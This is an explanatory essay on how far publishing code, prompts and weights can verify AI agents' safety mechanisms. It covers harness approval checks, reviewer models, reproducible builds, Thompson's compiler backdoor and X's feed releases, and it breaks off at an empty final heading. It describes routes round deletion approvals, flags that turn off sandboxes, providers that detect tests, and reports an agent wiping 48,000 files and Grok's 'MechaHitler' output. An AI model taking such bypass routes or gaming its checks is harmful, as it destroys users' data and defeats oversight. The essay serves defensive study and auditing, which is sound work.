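# How far source code transparency can establish trust in deployed AI safety mechanisms

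## What is published, what runs, and where the safety mechanisms sit

Source code is the human-readable text of a program, and source code transparency is the practice of letting outsiders read it. In AI, the practice has spread beyond code. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) identifies seven components of an AI system that a company can open or keep closed, and companies open different ones. Anthropic and xAI publish the standing instructions they give their chatbots, Claude and Grok. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek lets anyone download the weights of its R1 model, the billions of numbers learned in training. OpenAI keeps the code of its coding agent, Codex, in a public repository.

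The hope is that openness lets anyone check. Blankvoort (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, gives the example of LAION-5B, a very large dataset for training image generators. Because it was open, outsiders could audit what many major image models had learned from. Nobel and colleagues mention one such audit, which found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in a widely used open dataset.

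The code a company publishes may not be the code it runs, or may not contain the behaviour that people worry about. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in *Accountable Algorithms*, raised both problems about automated decisions on tax audits, visas and credit. Even if a tax agency fully discloses its rule for choosing whom to audit, the person it picks can still wonder whether it used that rule. When a system learns its rule from data, the source code contains the learning method but not the rule. Kroll and colleagues concluded that disclosing source code is often not enough to show that a process is fair, and often unnecessary, since cryptography can sometimes prove that a secret program followed a fixed rule.

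### From source code to a working agent

A compiler or build system usually translates source code into a binary, a file of machine instructions that few people can read. It usually also adds libraries, which are code that other people wrote. Companies mostly ship the binary. Programs in Python and some other languages skip the separate translation, but a company still bundles the files and ships the bundle. Readers can therefore learn what a shipped program does from source code only if the program was built from that code.

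Programmers write training code, which runs over a huge body of data and adjusts a model's weights until its output suits them. A second program, the inference code, then applies the weights. It turns the user's text into numbers, runs them through the weights to get a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, picks one, and repeats the process. This code contains no rules about weapons or politeness, and two models with opposite habits can share every line of it. Nobel and colleagues warn that even complete openness about the code does not define or predict how an AI system behaves, because its behavior depends largely on the weights. The inference stack consists of the inference code, the libraries and drivers underneath it, the server program that queues requests, and the chips.

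A model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a harness, which is ordinary code that gives the model tools, permissions and instructions. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding-agent harnesses, ranging from about a hundred lines to around a million, and defines an agent as a model plus a harness. Anthropic's documentation, cited in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), likewise describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

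Suppose a user types "clean up this project". The harness combines the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), a description of the available tools and the user's message, and sends them to the model. The model might reply with a request to run a command that deletes a folder of old logs. The harness checks the request against its policy, then refuses it, asks the user, or passes the command to the operating system. It adds the result, including any error messages, to the text the model reads next, and the loop repeats until the model stops requesting tools. The most important point for safety is that nothing on the disk changes until the harness runs the tool, as the lecture slides *Coding agent fundamentals* note.

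Harnesses affect much more than permissions. In a test reported in the same slides, LangChain, a maker of agent software, kept the model fixed and reworked the harness. The agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 52.8 to 66.5. Harness code also changes far more often than models do, as *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) observes, so an update can alter what an agent does without changing its weights. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, concludes that nobody can assess a deployed agent by evaluating its model alone.

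### Code, text, weights and settings

A safety mechanism is any part of an AI system meant to prevent harm. Its location in the system determines what readers can learn about it from published material.

Approval checks and sandboxes are code. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a page of the Codex manual, distinguishes the two. The sandbox limits what the agent can do, such as which folders it can write to and whether it can reach the network. The approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. On a user's own machine, the operating system enforces the sandbox, so its limits hold whatever the model outputs. Many harnesses also let users add hooks, which are commands that the harness runs at fixed points in its loop. A hook can block a tool call, and *YUL* (2026) contrasts this deterministic control with prompt instructions, which depend on the model's judgement. Developers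 differ considerably in how many of these mechanisms they build. Barbaste and colleagues found that Mini-SWE-Agent, the hundred-line harness, limits cost and the number of steps but little else. The developers of another harness, Pi, deliberately left out a sandbox because they thought users might mistake a partial one for real protection.

A system prompt is text that can instruct a model never to delete anything, but nothing forces the model to comply. A prompt can still change the model's behavior, sometimes for the worse, without any change to the weights. Nobel and colleagues recount how xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims so long as it could substantiate them, and how within days Grok was calling itself MechaHitler.

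Developers train a model on examples until it declines certain requests, and these trained refusals are stored in the weights, not in any line of code. Many filters work in a similar way. A second, smaller model reads the request or the answer and scores how dangerous it is. The code around this model may be only three lines that fetch the score, compare it with a threshold and block anything above it, so the code does not show how the model arrives at the score.

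Server settings determine whether the filter is on, what its threshold is, which version of the model the server loads, and whether anyone receives the monitor's alerts. An engineer can change these settings in seconds, and the change may not appear in the public repository.

Real safeguards are often spread across these places. Codex, for example, can send approval requests to a reviewer model instead of the user. Code routes these requests and stops the action if the reviewer crashes or takes too long. A policy text sets out what the reviewer should refuse. OpenAI publishes this text with the code, but a business customer can replace part of it. The reviewer's judgement comes from its weights, and a setting determines whether a reviewer is used. OpenAI explains that even when one is used, it does not look at routine actions that the sandbox already allows. Someone who reads the repository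 can see the routing code and the standard policy, but not the reviewer's weights or the settings on any particular machine.

### An agent with three safety claims

A hypothetical company sells an AI agent for office work. It publishes the agent's harness code, system prompt, safety filter and model weights, and makes three claims.

- Claim A: the agent asks before it deletes files. The harness code enforces this.
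- Claim B: the agent's model refuses to help anyone make biological weapons. Training put the refusal into the weights.
- Claim C: every request passes through the published safety filter. Whether that happens depends on how the company has configured its servers.

Claim A is the one that users are most likely to need on an ordinary day, though it may sound trivial beside the other two. In September 2026, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, a developer reported that Claude Code had wiped 48,218 files from a live project in under two minutes. The evidence is one Reddit post, which its author has since deleted. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to junctions, links that make one folder appear inside another. If that is right, an approval prompt might not have saved the files. Claim A guarantees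 a prompt but not an informative one, so a person could have agreed to delete one folder without realising that it led to others.

Claim B poses a different problem, because a reader will not find the refusal in the code even if the company publishes every line it has ever written. For claim C, a reader can find the filter and see that the code calls it. But whether the filter is on will depend on a setting whose value is stored on a machine the reader cannot see.

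### Whose computer, and whose fault

What users can check depends on who runs the software. People who build it from source and run it on their own computers choose what to build and can look up the settings that apply. They can also disable the protections themselves. In Codex, one command-line option turns off the approval prompts, and another, "--yolo" for short, also removes the sandbox. When a company runs the software as a service, users send requests over the network and receive answers. They can read the published code, but they cannot see the binary or the settings the company uses.

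Many agents run partly on the user's machine and partly on the vendor's servers. The Codex harness can run on a laptop, inside a sandbox that the laptop enforces, while the model runs on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI also offers a cloud version that runs in containers it manages. A laptop user could check something like claim A on their own machine but would still have to take something like claim C on trust.

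It also matters whether the provider is careless or cheating. A careless provider means well but makes mistakes, such as shipping an old version or forgetting to switch the filter back on after a repair. Kroll and colleagues describe a radiation machine that was used on patients because its manufacturer's claims were trusted. A subtle software bug let it give unsafe doses, and three people died. A cheating provider knows that its claim is false. It may run a cheaper model than the one it advertises, or write software that recognises when it is being tested, as Volkswagen did for emissions.

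Other threats come from insiders, suppliers and states. An insider, such as an engineer with a grudge, can alter a server without the company's knowledge. Such changes can go unnoticed for years, whoever makes them. Kroll and colleagues cite long-undetected back doors in security products, including Juniper's NetScreen devices, which experts had reviewed. A supplier controls something the company builds on, such as a library, a compiler, a chip or a rented data centre. For agents, Liu adds plug-ins and tool wrappers to this list. A state can order a company to change its system and keep the change secret, or it can break in and make the change itself.

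Evidence that is good against one of these parties can be worthless against another. A log that shows the filter running helps a company catch its own mistakes. It proves little about a company that cheats, because logs are ordinary files that whoever controls the machine can rewrite.

### Hashes, signatures, commitments and logs

Most ways to improve on this rely on a few cryptographic tools. The simplest is the hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 characters beginning 185f8db3. If the company publishes the hash of its binary, a user can compute the hash of a downloaded copy and compare the two. A match shows that the files are identical, but not that the software works well or that a remote server is running it.

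A digital signature ties a file to a key holder. The signer keeps a secret key, which is needed to make a valid signature, and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check it. If a provider signs version 1.4 of its harness and a criminal puts a doctored copy on a download site, the signature won't match the copy and the user's computer will reject it. Signing gives no protection against a cheating provider, because the provider holds the secret key and can sign whatever it likes.

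A commitment is a published value that binds someone to a file without revealing it. Kroll and colleagues compare it to a document in a sealed envelope. Two people can use a commitment to play rock, paper, scissors by text message. Alice picks "rock", adds a long random string, and sends Bob the hash of both together. Bob replies "paper". Alice then reveals her word and the random string, and Bob recomputes the hash to check that she has not switched to "scissors". Without the random string, Bob could have hashed all three words before replying and seen which one matched. Similarly, a laboratory could commit to a model's weights on the day of a safety test, keep them secret, and later show an inspector that they have not changed.

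A transparency log is a public list that people can add to but cannot edit without detection. Suppose that on Monday the company's log contains the hashes of versions 1.0 and 1.1, and the log's operator publishes one short value computed from the whole list. On Tuesday the company adds version 1.2 and secretly replaces the entry for 1.1. Anyone who kept Monday's value can detect that Tuesday's list does not extend Monday's. If users insist on logged versions and somebody watches the log, it is hard for a company to deny having released a bad version, or to give one customer a version that nobody else can see. The log cannot stop the company from releasing a bad version.

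The most ambitious tool is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that a computation was done correctly which reveals nothing else about its secret inputs. For example, suppose Alice wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, differ in colour, without telling him which is which. He holds them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and she tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would be guessing, and her chance of being right twenty times in a row would be less than one in a million. After twenty correct answers, he is convinced that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red. For AI, the hope is that a provider could prove that a particular committed model gave a particular answer while keeping the weights secret.

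### The checks that have to succeed

For a hosted agent like the company's, publication supports a safety claim only if the published files match what runs at every step in producing the answer the user sees.

1. Someone competent has read the source, found the mechanism in it and seen that nothing gets round it.
2. The binary came from that source, and nobody added anything on the way.
3. The server that answers users has loaded that binary, with the settings that the company declared. The main tool here is remote attestation, a hardware-signed statement of what a machine has loaded.
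4. Where the claim concerns the model's behaviour, someone has managed to establish that behaviour from the weights, which nobody can read as they would read code.
5. The answers come from those weights, and the company has not swapped in a compressed, retrained or cheaper model.
6. The system that safety testers examined is the one that users get, down to the prompts and filters.

The claims about the agent depend on different checks. A user who builds the harness at home can largely settle claim A by reading the source and checking the build, and needs evidence about a server only if the company hosts the harness. The harness code is nearly irrelevant to claim B, which depends on whether anyone can tell from the weights, or from tests, that the model refuses, and whether those same weights produce the answers users receive. Claim C depends mainly on what the server runs, since the filter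 can be off even if its code is flawless. If the filter is a learned model, someone has to judge its weights too.

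## Reading the source: which safety claims code can support

Claim A, that the agent asks before it deletes files, is too loosely worded to check against code. A reviewer first has to restate it as a property that a program either has or lacks, such as "no file disappears from the disk unless a person has approved its removal". The reviewer then has to find every code path that could violate this property and see whether the approval check covers each one.

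It helps to work backwards from an effect to the code that causes it. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, did this with the code of the social network X, which is roughly 615,000 lines long and far too large to read in full. They began with the timeline that users see and traced each decision back to the code that produced it. Before drawing conclusions from a piece of code, they also checked that the live product still calls it, because unused code can stay in a repository for years. For claim A, the effect is a missing file, so the reviewer starts from every instruction that can remove a file and traces what leads to it.

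### Following claim A through a harness

Suppose the reviewer opens the hypothetical company's harness and finds the delete tool.

```python
def delete_file(path):
    if ask_user("Delete " + path + "?"):
        os.remove(path)
```

This function is fine. It asks, and it deletes only if the user agrees. But the harness also has a tool that runs commands.

```python
def run_command(command):
    if first_word(command) in ["ls", "cat", "grep", "find"] \
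       or ask_user("Run " + command + "?"):
        shell(command)
```

The programmer let the agent run four commands without asking because people normally use them to look at files. But `find` has an option that deletes whatever it finds, and any of the four can overwrite a file if the command redirects its output to that file. The agent can therefore destroy files without triggering the check in `delete_file`, and a reviewer who read only that tool would have approved the agent.

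The command tool is the most obvious way round the check, but a reviewer would have to look at several others.

| Path | What the reviewer has to find out |
|---|---|
| File-writing tool | Does it ask before replacing a file's contents with nothing? |
| Scripts | If the model writes a script and then runs it, does the user see what the script deletes, or only its name? |
| Standing permissions | Does "always allow", given once for a harmless command, cover a later deletion? |
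| Sub-agents | What happens when a helper agent runs in the background and has nobody to ask? |
| Plug-ins | Do tools written by other people go through the same check? |
| Project settings | Can a settings file inside a downloaded folder turn the questions off? |

A reviewer who checks paths one by one may never finish, because the command tool can start any program on the machine. In a better design, the harness runs every command in a sandbox where the operating system blocks changes to the user's files, and it hands all changes to one small program that asks before removing anything. The reviewer then needs to read that program and the sandbox's settings, and can skip most of the rest. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) draws a similar distinction for organisations, treating an instruction in a project file as only a preference, a permission rule as a control, and a sandbox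 as a boundary.

Code review cannot support claim B, because the refusal is in the model's weights. For claim C, a reader can establish that every request reaching the server program goes through the filter if the filter is switched on. Checking this may reveal a debugging route that skips the filter, or code that lets requests through whenever the filter crashes. The open-source harness OpenHands handles crashes well, according to Barbaste and colleagues, because it rates an action as high risk if one of its risk analysers breaks.

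### What outsiders found in real harnesses

Reviewers have plenty of harness code to study. Codex, Gemini CLI and several others are open source, and Claude Code's source became public by accident on 31 March 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had uploaded the original code to npm, a site where developers share software, instead of only the finished version. AkitaOnRails' *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026) put the leak at 512,000 lines in 1,900 files. Anthropic called it human error and removed the package, but *Inside Claude Code* reported that people had already copied the code more than 40,000 times.

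Engineers who studied the leaked code found more than 40 tools, each with its own permission gate. Barbaste and colleagues, who included the leaked copy in their comparison, describe three layers of checks: fixed rules, then a model that classifies the action, then a question to the user. So even in ordinary approval code, a reader reaches a point where the outcome depends on a model's weights. The same is true of Codex, which uses a reviewer model.

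"Asks first" would also mean different things in different harnesses. Mistral Vibe remembers an "always allow" answer across sessions. In Claude Code, a background sub-agent cannot ask the user a question, and the harness treats that as a refusal. Pi runs its built-in tools without asking. Hermes, from Nous Research, blocks a dozen kinds of catastrophic command, such as wiping the whole disk, even when the user has turned all questions off. It reads that setting only at start-up, so a malicious plug-in cannot change it later. When commands run inside a container, though, Hermes skips its checks for dangerous commands unless the container can reach a folder on the host machine. A reader can find all of these details in the source, but a vendor's one-line safety claim would leave them out.

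Outsiders have also found real flaws. *ParseGap* (2026) tested eight production coding agents and found 17 root causes of mismatches between what the agents authorised and what the shell executed, 15 of which were defects in enforcement. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes vulnerabilities in Claude Code that the security firm Check Point disclosed in February 2026 and Anthropic has fixed. Settings inside a downloaded project could take effect before the user saw any warning, so the approval dialog worked but appeared too late. A reviewer who checked only that the dialog was present would have missed the vulnerabilities, because the fault was in the order of events.

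Careful readers also make mistakes. In the April 2026 edition of their study, Barbaste and colleagues described Codex's policy rules as TOML, a format for settings. By July they had corrected this to Starlark, a small programming language, which the rules had used all along. The April edition also contrasted Codex with Claude Code because Codex had no model reviewing its approvals, but by July it had one. A review of a harness covers only one version, so it goes out of date quickly.

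### Many eyes, and then machine eyes

Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library, came to light in 2014 and put most internet users at risk. It is the usual counterexample to the argument, often made by defenders of open source, that bugs do not survive long in code that many people can read. Kroll and colleagues point out that it came from a common programming error and went unnoticed for two years, even though anyone could read the code. Experts had reviewed the code, and the best commercial bug-finding tools, built to catch this class of error, missed the flaw because its structure differed slightly from what they checked for.

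Heartbleed was an honest mistake, but a cheating provider can hide things in its code on purpose. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers write code that looks innocent but misbehaves, for example by miscounting votes. Code that people are allowed to read may also go unread, because few will spend weeks on somebody else's approval logic for nothing.

AI has shown that the many-eyes argument for open source was weaker than its defenders thought. In early 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting on verifying claims about AI systems, mentions the finding because Anthropic had withheld the model from the public over worries about cyberattacks. Several of those operating systems and browsers are open source, and volunteers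 and paid experts had been reading their code for decades.

The same result makes publication more useful from now on. A user with a capable model can have it search half a million lines for ways round an approval check, which no volunteer would have done. Attackers can run the same search, and if they find a hole first, users are worse off, at least until somebody fixes it. Keeping the source secret is a weak defence, as Anthropic's packaging error showed. If an AI reviewer finds no holes, that is better evidence than a human's quick look, but it doesn't prove there are none.

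### What no checker can do, and what a proof can

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, shows that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has a given safety property. The theorem covers every non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning any such property that some programs have and others lack.

Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program would ever delete a file without asking. For any calculation P that touches no files, we could write a program that runs P and then deletes a file without asking. This program deletes the file exactly when P finishes, so the checker's verdict would also reveal whether P finishes. But Alan Turing proved that no program can tell this for every calculation, so the checker cannot exist. If it did, people could settle many conjectures in arithmetic by running it on a program that searches for a counterexample and deletes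 a file if it finds one.

The theorem shows that no single method works for all programs. It doesn't show that nobody can ever prove software safe, though people sometimes read it that way. A company needs to check only one program, which it wrote and can rewrite. A checker that sometimes returns "can't tell" is possible, and when it does, programmers can simplify the code until the checker accepts it. Kroll and colleagues note that some programming languages make the Heartbleed mistake impossible, because the language rejects or stops any program that reads memory it shouldn't. They also argue that verification works far better on systems designed for it than on systems checked afterwards. The small deletion program in the sandboxed design is an example of a system designed for verification.

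Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every possible input. Testing cannot do this, because there are nearly always more inputs than anyone can try. The aviation industry uses formal methods on flight software, where crashes of the program can mean crashes of the vehicle. For the deletion program, the property might be:

*For every file f and every time t, if the program removes f at time t, then the user approved the removal of f at some earlier time s.*

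A proof of this would cover every sequence of requests a model could send, including those prompted by a malicious web page, so it would not depend on the model behaving well. Such a proof is about the best evidence available for a safety mechanism made of code.

The proof would also leave a lot open, because it covers only the sentence above, called the specification. If the user approved deleting a report last March and has since written a new report with the same name, the specification allows the program to delete the new one today. It doesn't cover overwriting. If f stands for a name and the name is a link to another folder, the user may have approved one thing and lost another, as may have happened in the 48,000-file deletion. The specification also leaves "approved" undefined, so a user who clicks yes to everything satisfies it. A better specification can fix most of these faults,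 but only after someone notices them. The proof also assumes that the compiler, the operating system and the processor work as documented.

The main objection to proving a whole program correct used to be that it took specialists a very long time, so few companies outside safety-critical industries tried. AI models can now write many of these proofs. The work suits AI unusually well because a small separate program checks every step and rejects a proof that fails, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, the MIT computer scientist Adam Chlipala discussed at the workshop in May how cheaper verification could help eliminate vulnerabilities in both software and hardware. Participants thought that advances in formal methods were helping to make well-assured AI infrastructure feasible, though many of the approaches they discussed were not yet ready for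 use at scale. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining work is in the specification. That favours claim A, which someone can state in a sentence or two, over claim B, because nobody has a mathematical definition of helping someone to make a biological weapon.

### Whether disclosure is necessary or sufficient

Half of the argument in *Accountable Algorithms* is that disclosing source code is unnecessary. Outsiders may not need a program's source if a proof can show that the program has a given property. For example, an agency can prove that it applied the same secret rule to everyone, a property Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity.

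Disclosing source code is not sufficient to establish trust. Besides the limits of reading code, disclosure doesn't show how officials used the program. For example, the United States awards some visas by lottery. Suppose the government published all the code for a program that gives every applicant a random number and picks the lowest ones. An official who wanted a friend to win could rerun the program until the friend was picked and announce that run as the result, rigging the draw without changing the code. A procedure that fixes the random numbers in a way no official controls would help. Disclosure is also less useful for systems that change constantly, because the published rule may be obsolete by the time anyone has studied it.

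One good reply from defenders of openness is that procedural regularity is a low bar. As Kroll and colleagues say, proving that an agency applied the same secret rule to everyone does not show that the rule is good. People need to know what the rule is to argue about it. If the company proved that its agent always follows a secret deletion policy, users would still want to read the policy.

Another reply is that source access improves every other kind of check. A tester who can see the code can run every test an outsider can, and can also choose better ones. If the code treats all files under a certain size alike, one test covers all of them. Kroll and colleagues agree with this too, but they object to relying on disclosure alone.

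Publishing a rule may also help people game it. Tax cheats, for example, could avoid an audit if they knew exactly what triggers one. But Kroll and colleagues add that gaming is worthwhile only when people can easily change whatever the rule measures. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who wrote about Twitter's code for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2023, argued that the risk of gaming is in principle no argument against transparency, because platforms can detect gaming and make their systems harder to game. The risk is greater for a content filter, whose exact threshold would help someone evade it, than for an approval check, which should work just as well when everybody knows how it works.

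Kroll himself later argued against the idea that software is too mysterious to hold anyone accountable for it. *The fallacy of inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) argues that algorithms are fundamentally understandable. The two sides are closer than the slogan "neither necessary nor sufficient" suggests, since both would want the company to publish its deletion program with an accompanying proof.

### X's "For You" algorithm

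X, formerly Twitter, has published code for its "For You" feed several times since 2023. This is the best-documented attempt to earn trust by publishing a live AI system's code. Only parts of the feed are safety mechanisms, such as the filters that remove posts a model has labelled as violent.

Twitter made the first release on 31 March 2023. Narayanan pointed out that it lacked the trained models and the data behind them, so nobody could run the system to see why it recommended a particular post. Twitter also left out the code that trained its detectors for most kinds of rule-breaking content. The most informative item was a formula that weighted each type of engagement. By the figures that Bekavac and Mayer cite, one reply weighed as much as 27 likes, or 150 if the post's author engaged with it. But the weights were not in the code. Twitter changed them often, stored them elsewhere and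 had to publish them separately. The code did show that Twitter multiplied paying subscribers' scores by two to four, but readers could not tell from this how much further subscribers' posts travelled, because reach depends on how users react.

Bekavac and Mayer audited the large update that followed in 2025. They traced a paying user's reply through the system to a stranger's timeline. A filter, whose rule is fully visible, checks that the reply is less than 48 hours old. A ranking model then predicts how likely the viewer is to like it, answer it and so on, but the model runs on a server outside the release. The code multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. All 30 published weights default to zero, so with the published values every post would score zero. The code then multiplies the score by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author, and by 0.75 again because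 the post is a reply. That leaves 0.5625 of the original score, unless X has set other values on its servers. Finally, if X has switched them on, four filters remove posts that its language model, Grok, has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. X did not publish definitions for any of these labels.

The audit found 13 places where running code depends on something that X left out. The omissions include the ranking models, Grok's instructions and the switches that determine which components run. The parts that rank and filter posts, which matter most to users, were mostly among the hardest to inspect. X's release also contained code from 2023 that the new feed no longer used, including filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. A reader who found those filters and did not check whether anything called them could have wrongly reported that X was still using them.

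Bekavac and Mayer's audit still found that Grok, when enabled, labels posts by political leaning, and that the code can log how many left, right and neutral posts each viewer receives. They found no sign in the release that the label affects ranking, which agrees with a comment in the code. But they could not tell what other, unpublished systems do with the logs. The audit gave them precise questions about this, which some researchers may be able to put to X under European law.

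In January 2026 X published a new system in a new repository, having replaced nearly all the hand-written ranking rules with a model based on Grok that predicts 15 kinds of engagement. PPC Land (2026) found that the release lacked the engagement weights, the trained model, the training data and the advertising code, which Elon Musk, X's owner, had promised to include. X described the published code as only representative of the model it used internally. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun of Cornell called the release "redacted" and said that it gave a false sense that outsiders could audit the feed. Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz, who simulates social networks, had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs. X had published engagement weights in 2023 but now withheld them "for security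 reasons". The move to a learned model also meant that more of the feed's behaviour depended on learned parameters rather than on the code.

The release of 15 May 2026 dealt with part of Lazzaroni's complaint. X (2026) added a pipeline that outsiders could run from end to end, and components for advertising and for analysing the content of posts. *What changed*, an anonymous guide for marketers, notes that the model files were for demonstration and that the live system might differ. Outsiders could now run a version of the algorithm to better understand its design, but they could not conclude much about what X's users were seeing.

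On 13 August X went further and published code that affects a post's visibility. It also began testing a tool that shows people the labels limiting their own posts, according to *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026). *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reported that the release also included the working weights; according to its headline, copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as a like. Another anonymous guide, *What's missing*, lists what X still held back, including the live model's trained numbers, the instructions for the model that analyses posts, and several severity cutoffs, which X had replaced with the dummy value 9.99. If the list is right, readers can see that a safety rule compares a score with a threshold but not what the threshold is.

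Some of the most useful findings about the feed came from experiments on users. Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026) describes research with nearly 5,000 X users suggesting that turning on the "For You" feed may shift people's political opinions in a conservative direction, and that the shift lasts after they switch back to a chronological feed. Someone who read the complete source code and had every weight would probably not have predicted this effect.

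In July, Musk promised to publish X's entire codebase after a security review. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that he also promised to invite outside reviewers to check that the running system matches the public code. These reviewers would need access to X's build process and servers.

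## Checking that the program was built from the published source

Suppose a reviewer has read all the source code for the hypothetical company's harness and is satisfied that the agent asks before it deletes anything. The program that users run may still differ from that source for mundane reasons. An engineer may have built the release on a laptop that held an unfinished change, or built last month's version by mistake.

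A program can also differ from its published source because somebody attacked the build. *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich and White, 2026) mentions Ultralytics, a widely used computer-vision package. Attackers hijacked the project's automated build and put a cryptocurrency miner into the files that users downloaded. A careful reading of the computer-vision code would not have revealed the miner.

### Thompson's compiler

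Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a much subtler attack in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He showed how to plant a backdoor in a program without leaving any trace of it in the source code of any program on the machine, including the compiler.

Ken Thompson wanted `login`, the program that checks passwords, to accept a secret password of his own as well as each user's real one. He could have added this to the source of `login`, but anyone who read the source would have seen it.

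So he altered the compiler instead. Whenever it compiled a file containing a particular line from `login`, it added the code for the secret password. The source of `login` was now clean, but the compiler's source contained the trick, and a reader would soon have found it there.

Thompson's last step was to remove the backdoor from the compiler's source too. He made the compiler look for a second pattern, found in the compiler's own source. When it found that pattern, it added both alterations to the new compiler it was producing. Thompson compiled this version once, installed the binary and restored the compiler's original source. After that, anyone who rebuilt the compiler from clean source got a rigged compiler, which would still produce a rigged `login` from clean source.

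For this to work, the added code has to write out a full copy of itself, including the part that does the copying. This is possible even in English. Anyone who follows this instruction will write out an exact copy of it: *Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*

Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He had read of this kind of backdoor in an Air Force document that he could no longer identify. It was *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974), Paul Karger and Roger Schell's study of the Multics operating system. The report made an early case for source code transparency, suggesting that buyers demand source code so that they could inspect a system on delivery. It also raised one of the best objections, warning that such a backdoor could defeat the inspection.

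Thompson remarked in 2023 that nobody had ever asked him for the code. The programmer Russ Cox then asked for it and ran it on an emulator of 1970s Unix, as he describes in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (Cox, 2023). The attack took 99 lines of code and a 20-line script. A clean compiler was 10,724 bytes long and the rigged one 12,918. Cox installed the rigged compiler and used it to rebuild both the compiler and `login` from untouched source. The new compiler was again 12,918 bytes long, and he could log in as the machine's administrator with Thompson's password, "codenih". He also wrote a version for the modern language Go, in which the rigged compiler made a program written to print "hello, world" print "backdoored!" instead.

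In the 1970s Thompson let another group at Bell Labs copy his rigged compiler. The group became suspicious only because a bug made the compiler grow as it recompiled itself. By Thompson's account, they broke the copying mechanism without working out what it was.

The same attack could defeat claim A, that the agent asks before it deletes files. The company wrote its harness in Python, so an attacker would rig the compiler that builds the Python interpreter, which runs the harness. The interpreter could then skip the call to `ask_user` whenever it reached the delete tool, and nobody would find the reason in the source of the harness, the interpreter or the compiler.

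Real attackers have seldom needed a method as clever as Thompson's. In 2015, criminals persuaded app developers to download a doctored copy of Xcode, Apple's programming tool, which added malicious code to thousands of iPhone apps. The defences against Thompson's attack are still worth having because they also catch cruder attacks and honest mistakes.

### Rebuilding the program and comparing

The main defence is for outsiders to rebuild the program, in this case the company's harness, and see whether they get the same file. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, tools and instructions can produce a bit-for-bit identical binary.

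1. The company publishes the exact source of the release, with a record of the compiler, libraries and settings that it used.
2. A rebuilder, meaning a person or organisation independent of the company, installs the same tools on its own machine and builds the source.
3. The rebuilder computes the hash of the result and compares it with the hash of the file that users download.
4. If the hashes match, the rebuilder signs and publishes a statement that they do. If they don't, it looks for the bytes that differ and tries to explain them.

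Step 4 is necessary because most mismatches have innocent causes. Many build tools write the current date and time into the binary, so two builds a second apart have different hashes. Others include the build folder's path, so a build in `/home/alice` differs from one in `/home/bob`. If a tool packs a folder's files in whatever order the disk lists them, two machines can pack the same files differently. Cox's first two rigged compilers differed in six bytes only because he had compiled one from `ccevil.c` and the other from `cc.c`.

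Programmers can remove these differences by using the date of the last source change instead of the current time, leaving out folder names, and sorting files before packing them. The Reproducible Builds project coordinates this work and has built tools to help. One tool, diffoscope, takes two files apart and locates what differs, according to the project's July report (Reproducible Builds, 2026). Another, disorderfs, deliberately introduces disorder into a file system to test whether the build still gives the same result. Removing even harmless differences, such as a wrong date, matters because a backdoor could hide among thousands of them that everyone has learned to ignore.

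Debian, a volunteer-run Linux distribution, has made about as much progress with such checks as any large project. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) gives figures from a service that rebuilds the packages Debian distributes. In May 2026 the service could reproduce 97.2% of the packages for ordinary PC processors in "forky", the next release, and 95.6% of those in "trixie", the current one. For packages that work on any processor, the figures were 98.3% and 91.7%. The rate for trixie's security updates, which users need to install fastest, was only about 83%, though few packages were involved.

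Debian began to enforce reproducibility in the same month. Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that its software now blocks new packages from the next release if rebuilders can't reproduce them, and blocks existing packages if they stop being reproducible. Maintainers can ask for exceptions. Fedora, another Linux distribution, aims for at least 99% reproducibility in version 45, according to Levsen's slides for a July talk, *bornhack.dk talk, WIP. almost there* (2026).

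An attacker needs only one package, so even these high percentages leave room for an attack. Levsen gives the example of one computer with 2,268 packages, 60 of which were not reproducible. If one of those 60 runs with full privileges, a backdoor in it could change anything else on the machine, including the 2,208 reproducible packages.

Rebuilding also gets harder with time. The July report from Reproducible Builds describes an experiment on F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps. Researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had once confirmed as reproducible. They succeeded with 83%, and 94% of those still matched bit for bit, or about 78% of the total. In most of the failures, something the app depended on had disappeared. A company that wants outsiders to be able to check an old release, perhaps after an accident, has to preserve the tools and libraries as well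 as the source.

### Three rebuilders and one compiler

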